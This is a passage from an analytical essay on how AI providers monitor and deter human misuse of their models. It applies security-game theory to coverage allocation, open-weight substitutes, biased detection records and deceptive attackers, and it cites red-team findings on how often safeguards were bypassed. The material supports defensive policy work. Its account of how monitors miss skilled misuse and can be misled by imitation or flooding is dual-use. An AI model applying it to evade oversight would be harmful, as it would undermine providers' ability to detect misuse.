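The assistant adds 0.9 successes a year with safeguards and 2.45 without them. Multiplying each figure by the damage per success gives the risk, which the provider compares with its limit.

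Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's six assumptions are false, though they don't say which. They argue that a developer can make all of them conservative:

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
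5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant.
6. Novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The second and third look especially doubtful when misusers adapt. Someone who publishes a way around the safeguards may help many others at once and attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Fixing the number of attempts also leaves out part of deterrence, because novices in the model may run out of patience but are never kept from starting by fear of punishment.

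The method has trouble with harms that need only a few queries. The hypothetical provider allows itself a month to respond when risk rises. That was fast enough in one simulation, where a single technique suddenly defeated every safeguard but risk took three months to exceed the limit. A month would be far too slow if a misuser could get a few answers and do the harm within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

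The comparison with "no assistant" also depends on what else is available. Suppose another company releases an unmonitored model that is exactly as useful to novices as the protected assistant. Expected successes without the assistant then rise from 0.55 to 1.45, so the assistant adds none. The provider's measured risk falls to zero, although its service hasn't changed and the world is more dangerous. Two providers with similar models could each cite the other's model to claim that their own adds no risk.

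### Open-weight models as an outside option

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it privately, so nobody can monitor all its users or ban them. The difference in capability between these models and the best closed ones limits how much a misuser loses by leaving a provider.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also compared an open-weight model with earlier closed ones. Epoch AI uses an index to track general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a similar index to cybersecurity. The most recent general comparison is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight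 Models?* (2026).

| Source and month in 2026 | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

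Public tests may make open models look less far behind than they are. The LessWrong forum post *how far behind are open models* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

A few months can also make a large difference on the hardest tasks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the open-weight Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. In a test on 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the leading models achieved about 20 times on average.

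But the US models were tested with their safeguards off, and misusers face the versions with safeguards on. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests and never got past Claude's. The report was published by Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but the government testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive work. A misuser may therefore be better off with a slightly weaker model that always complies than with a stronger one that refuses.

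It may also be cheaper. AISI estimates that one long test run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that with about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 could use published fixes to attack Firefox before the fixes reached users. In biology, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an August 2025 test of laboratory know-how and troubleshooting in which OpenAI's open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model.

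### When several providers defend separately

A rival provider is another outside option, but it also monitors its users. Suppose two identical providers each inspect half of weapons requests, and each loses 20 if misuse succeeds on its own service. If a misuser picks between them at random, each provider's expected loss is 5. If one raises its coverage to 51%, the misuser goes to the other. The first provider's expected loss falls to zero and the second's rises to 10, so the total is unchanged.

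Each provider then has a reason to inspect slightly more than the other. If this race pushed both inspection rates to 83%, the misuser would give up. But if an open-weight model is worth 3 to the misuser, and a ban would prevent the misuser from using that model, the misuser leaves both providers at 58% and the race stops there. Providers that bear little of the harm may never start the race, because inspection costs money and annoys customers.

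If providers share the names of people they ban, a misuser who is caught once loses access to all of them. Suppose a misuser can get a payoff of 5 from a rival provider and 3 from an open-weight model, and loses 2 if caught. The first provider has to inspect 71% of weapons requests to make the misuser go straight to the rival. If its bans also applied at the rival, inspecting 56% would be enough. But a mistaken ban would then shut an innocent person out of every service, and the companies would have to exchange information that identifies their users.

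Providers can avoid most of that problem by sharing the evasion methods they find. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, suppose one method works on two services, each with a discovery rate of 4 and a repair rate of 9. The method is worth twice as much to the attacker as one that works on a single service, so *θ* is 200 and the chance of compromise is 58%. If the providers find weaknesses independently and share them all, their joint discovery rate is 8 and the chance falls to 40%.

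### Whether displacement reduces harm

Displacement reduces harm if most misusers can't find an equally good substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how people look for a substitute when a company restricts a powerful AI system. Under the paper's baseline assumptions, 39% of sophisticated adversaries still lack one after a year. Opportunistic misusers usually have far fewer ways to get a substitute, so restriction may keep nearly all of them from using such a system. Even a small inconvenience may put them off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removing models from popular download sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although copies remain elsewhere.

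Police research offers some support too. Studies of extra patrols in high-crime places have mostly found that crime does not simply move to nearby areas. The Rajasthan checkpoints seem to have reduced drink-driving for a while, even on a road the police had never checked.

Delay also gives defenders time. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before similarly capable models became widely available. A misuser who must wait six months for an equally good model may find that defenders have already fixed the easiest targets.

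The misusers who can move elsewhere may be those who do the most damage. Suppose 80 of 100 misusers are casual and give up, while 20 belong to organised groups that find an equally good alternative. Successful misuse falls by 80%. But if each organised misuser does 50 times as much harm as a casual one, total harm falls by only about 7%. Once the organised groups run their own models, the provider can also no longer notice what they are doing and warn the police or the intended victims.

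Restrictions can also slow defenders down. In Commey's baseline, half of ordinary defenders still lack a substitute after a year, compared with 39% of sophisticated adversaries. These rates are assumptions, and Commey finds that the best policy can range from tight control to nearly unrestricted release, depending on which are used.

The case that displacement helps seems strongest for difficult work that open-weight models still do badly, and weakest for scam messages, which they can already write well. A provider could therefore base its coverage on how much more a misuser gains from its model than from the alternatives. If a free model is just as good at malware, the three-domain example gives malware no coverage. That would be a mistake if many people who ask for malware would never bother to set up their own model.

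## Estimating misusers' aims from the cases that are caught

A provider that bases its coverage on what misusers stand to gain has to estimate those gains. In *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia call the idea that a defender can determine an attacker's payoffs "perhaps the most troubling assumption" in security games.

A small error in estimating a misuser's gains can greatly increase the provider's expected loss. In the three-domain example, the provider assumes that the misuser gains 10 from an uncaught weapons request. Coverage of 0.61 for weapons and 0.39 for malware then leads the misuser to choose malware, and the provider expects to lose about 3. If the true gain is 10.6, weapons requests become slightly more attractive than malware requests, and the expected loss rises to 39. With the wider margin suggested earlier, 0.75 and 0.25, the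 misuser would switch to weapons only if the gain were more than 22.

Airport staff could at least list and rank what they were protecting, but an AI provider's list of domains is never complete. The provider also learns about misusers mostly from the ones it catches.

### What the records leave out

Suppose 100 clumsy and 100 skilled misusers use a service, and the provider detects 50% of the clumsy ones and 5% of the skilled ones. Its records contain 50 clumsy misusers and 5 skilled ones. If it assigns reviewers in proportion to recorded cases, clumsy misuse gets ten times as much attention as skilled misuse, although the groups are the same size. Collecting more data doesn't correct this, because ten times as many misusers would produce records of 500 and 50, which is the same ratio.

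The allocation can also perpetuate itself. Suppose two domains have 100 misusers each, and assigning a given percentage of reviewers to a domain catches that percentage of its misusers. A provider that starts by splitting its reviewers 60–40 catches 60 misusers in one domain and 40 in the other, which makes the split seem correct. If it then moves every reviewer to the domain with more cases, it will catch no more misusers in the other domain.

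A provider that knew its detection rates could estimate the number of misusers by dividing each count of caught cases by the matching rate. Catching 50 at a 50% rate and catching 5 skilled misusers at a 5% rate both give an estimate of 100. The provider can estimate the rates with test queries, but only for methods its testers know about. Dividing by a small rate also magnifies chance variation. The provider could easily have caught two skilled misusers or eight instead of five, which would give estimates of 40 or 160.

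If the provider occasionally inspects accounts at random, it doesn't need to know these rates, because every misuser is equally likely to be picked, whatever their classifier score. But this takes a lot of reviewers' time. If the 200 misusers are spread among a million accounts, reviewers would have to read 200,000 accounts to find about 20 from each group. At five minutes an account, that is about 2,100 eight-hour days of work.

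Sampling suspicious accounts more heavily takes much less reviewing time. Suppose a broad classifier flags 50,000 slightly unusual accounts, including those of 90 skilled misusers. Reviewing a random 11,000 of these would take about 115 days and find about 20 skilled misusers. Since reviewers read 22% of the group, each skilled misuser they find represents about 4.5, so they would estimate that the group contains about 90. The provider would still need a smaller sample of the other accounts to learn about the ten skilled misusers the classifier missed.

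Random selection corrects for which accounts reviewers read, but not for the misuse they fail to recognise. If they recognise 90% of clumsy misuse and 45% of skilled misuse, the clumsy group will look twice as large relative to the skilled group as it really is. Random reading can also turn up kinds of misuse that the provider had not thought of, but slowly. If a new kind appears in one conversation in 100,000, reading 10,000 conversations gives about a 10% chance of seeing it.

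### Learning from how misusers respond

A defender can learn more about what misusers stand to gain by changing monitoring coverage and watching how they respond than by counting them, because even a perfect count would not show those gains.

In the three-domain example, a misuser facing coverage of 0.5 for weapons and 0.5 for malware chooses weapons. At 0.75 and 0.25, the misuser chooses malware, so the switch happens in between. By repeatedly trying the midpoint, the provider can locate the switch, at a weapons coverage of 0.6, to within about 0.001 after ten responses. The provider can find the best coverage without ever learning that a weapons request is worth 10, because the best coverage depends only on where the misuser switches.

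Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala developed a general version of this search in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*. Each of the attacker's choices is best within some region of the defender's possible strategies. The method tries random strategies until it has a point in every region that isn't too small, then finds the boundaries between regions by repeated halving. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) discusses games in which this approach fails.

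The search also takes very long in security games, where a defender may have trillions of possible allocations. Blum and colleagues search over coverage probabilities instead, one for each target. Their method starts with the targets the attacker has already chosen and adds another only when the attacker chooses it. If the attacker ignores an unprotected target even as the defender protects the others more heavily, protecting it would gain the defender nothing. The method would suit a provider that cannot list every domain, if it could see attacks in the domains it leaves unprotected.

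Both methods assume that every attacker has the same payoffs and that nobody tries to mislead the defender. Blum and colleagues consider learning reasonable against smugglers but questionable against terrorists.

*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) allows several types of attacker to arrive in any order. It measures the defender's regret, which is how much less total utility the defender gets than the best single mixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have given. Its algorithms are "no-regret", meaning that average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

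In the table, *n* is the number of targets, *d* the number of possible allocations, *k* the number of attacker types and *T* the number of rounds. *F* is 1 divided by the smallest region's share of all strategies, and *L* reflects the precision of the numbers in the game. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Method | What the defender must observe | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
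| Letchford and colleagues | The attacker's choice in every round | One type, and no tiny regions | Very probably finds the best strategy in *Fn* log *n* + *dn*²*L* rounds |
| Blum and colleagues | The target attacked in every round | One type, and each region that exists contains a ball of radius 1/2ᴸ | With probability 1 − *δ*, comes within *ε* of the best payoff in *n*^6.5 × (log(*n*/*εδ*) + *L*) rounds |
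| Balcan and colleagues, first version | The attacker's type in every round | *k* types with known payoffs | Total regret of at most √(*Tn*²*k* log *nk*) |
| Balcan and colleagues, second version | Only which target the attacker chose | The same, with the order of attackers fixed in advance | Total regret of at most *T*^(2/3) × *nk* × (log *nk*)^(1/3) |

These worst-case guarantees can require a great deal of data. Doubling the number of targets multiplies *n*^6.5 by about 90. Halving the limit on average regret takes four times as many rounds if Balcan and colleagues' defender sees attackers' types, and eight times as many if it sees only the targets they attack.

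In the second version, the defender uses a few randomly chosen rounds to try strategies to which different types of attacker respond differently, and estimates the mix of types from the results. Because the defender chooses the rounds at random, the estimate is unbiased, just as an estimate from a random sample of accounts would be.

The defender must already know every type's payoffs, though, and needs to learn only how often each type appears. Balcan and colleagues prove that some restriction like this is necessary. If attackers can have any payoffs, regret can be as high as *T*/2 even when the defender sees each attacker's type after the attack. In the proof, each new attacker chooses a harmless target only if the defender's coverage is in the correct half of the range that worked against all earlier attackers. The defender guesses wrong half the time, although in hindsight one level of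 coverage would have worked against every attacker.

A defender can also lose more by experimenting than it gains from what it learns. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) gives an example with two equally likely types of attacker. Covering the more important target 60% of the time would reveal the attacker's type in one round, while covering it two thirds of the time would deter both types from attacking it. If the defender loses 1,000 units from an uncaught attack on that target and 1 from an uncaught attack on the other, it loses about 200 on average by experimenting. Knowing the type then reduces its losses by an average of about 0.08 a round, so it would need about 2,400 rounds to recover what it lost.

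### When undetected misuse leaves no record

A bombing is obvious whether or not guards were present, but a provider may never learn about misuse that it failed to detect. A week with no recorded malware requests could mean that nobody made any or that the provider missed them all. Statisticians call data with such gaps censored. When a learner gets censored feedback, its own choices affect which results it sees. None of the guarantees in the table covers this case. The second version by Balcan and colleagues comes closest, because in its experimental rounds the defender only has to know whether anyone attacked one chosen target.

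Following the allocation the game recommends can make misusers' aims harder to estimate. In the three-domain example, spam gets no coverage, so the provider would record no spam even if misusers valued it far more than the provider thought and sent thousands of requests. Moving 0.02 units of coverage from malware to spam would raise the provider's expected loss only from 3.05 to 3.15. If misusers then made 1,000 spam requests, the provider would catch about 20 and could estimate the total by dividing by 0.02. The standard error would be about 220, small enough to show that the payoffs the provider had assumed were wrong.

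### Misusers who imitate another type

A misuser who knows that the provider is learning may also deceive it. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The attacker gains 3 from target A, 1 from target B, and nothing from a guarded target. The defender loses 1 from any successful attack. The table compares an attacker who responds honestly with one who behaves as if A were also worth only 1.

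| | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | ¾ | ¼ | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Imitating another type | ½ | ½ | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The deception doubles the attacker's payoff. The defender can't detect it, because an attacker who really valued the targets equally could make the same choices.

Gan and colleagues proved that an attacker who can imitate any type does best by leading the defender to play its maximin strategy, as did Nguyen and Xu (2019) in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*. The defender can calculate that strategy from its own payoffs, so it gains nothing from what it learned about the attacker. In Nguyen and Xu's example with three targets, an attacker raises its payoff from ⅓ to 1 by drawing all protection away from the target it wants.

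In the three-domain example, a misuser who tricked the provider into using maximin would gain about 5.6 from each malware request instead of 2.8. Both papers leave out what the misuser gives up to keep up the pretence. At coverage of 0.8 for weapons and 0.2 for malware, the misuser would have to make a weapons request worth 0.4 instead of a malware request worth 4.4. That makes sense only for someone who expects to make many more requests and whose behaviour can shift the provider's estimates.

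An organisation with thousands of accounts may control enough of the attacks to gain from deception. In *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), one deceptive attacker among several gains significantly while controlling only some of the attacks. A skilled group could also flood the records. At an invented price of $20 an account, it could spend $4,000 on 200 accounts that send obvious malware requests. The records in the earlier example would then contain 250 clumsy cases, and the skilled share would fall from 9% to 2%.

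The main remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to a policy, a rule for how it will respond to whatever it learns. In the example with A and B, the defender could cover B with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5 whenever equal coverage looks best. The type that the attacker is imitating would then strictly prefer B, so the attacker would have to choose B as well to keep up the pretence. Its payoff would be about 0.5, less than the 0.75 from honesty.

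Gan and colleagues can compute the best policy efficiently for a security game with a fixed list of attacker types. For other cases they propose a policy based on quantal response. When targets are tied, it randomises which one the defender steers the attacker towards, which makes lying less reliable. In randomly generated games, the defender lost little by ignoring deception unless the attacker could imitate someone whose interests were directly opposed to the defender's. When that was possible, both policies usually helped, and the optimal one sometimes recovered nearly all of the loss. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows that outside security games, even approximating the best policy is computationally intractable in general.

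A patient defender can also use learning methods that tolerate some misleading responses, as Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) do in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) explains that this approach can induce honest responses when the attacker cares less about the future than the defender does. If a provider waited three months before acting on new data, a misuser who tried to mislead it would lose out immediately and benefit only later, if at all.

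### What a provider could use now

Waiting three months is difficult when new models are released so often. Each new model can change what misuse is worth and who attempts it, and misusers may switch to it within a day, as MiniMax did. Suppose misusers take a week to notice a change in coverage and the provider releases a model every two months. The provider then gets eight or nine rounds of learning before the payoffs change. That might be enough to locate one switching point against a single consistent misuser, but it is far too few for the guarantees in the table to be of much use. One unsolved problem Kim and colleagues list is how to learn about attackers from limited records of successful evasion.

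It is practical now for a provider to correct for detection rates and to inspect a small random sample in every domain. For each case, the provider should record the probability that it would select that account or query for inspection. Recording this takes almost no effort, and without it the provider may be unable to correct the counts later.

For spam and some kinds of fraud, the provider could also run the coverage experiments suggested earlier. Another source of evidence is what criminals pay for stolen cards or phishing services. Gan, Xu and colleagues similarly suggest surveying black-market prices to estimate what poachers gain.

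Experimenting with weapons requests would be reckless, and there are probably too few known cases to learn from. For these requests, the provider would do better to use maximin with its own estimates of harm. Misusers cannot manipulate maximin because it ignores their behaviour. As in the three-domain example, this caution may sacrifice little. But maximin protects only the domains on the provider's list, so the provider should also inspect some requests outside those domains at random.
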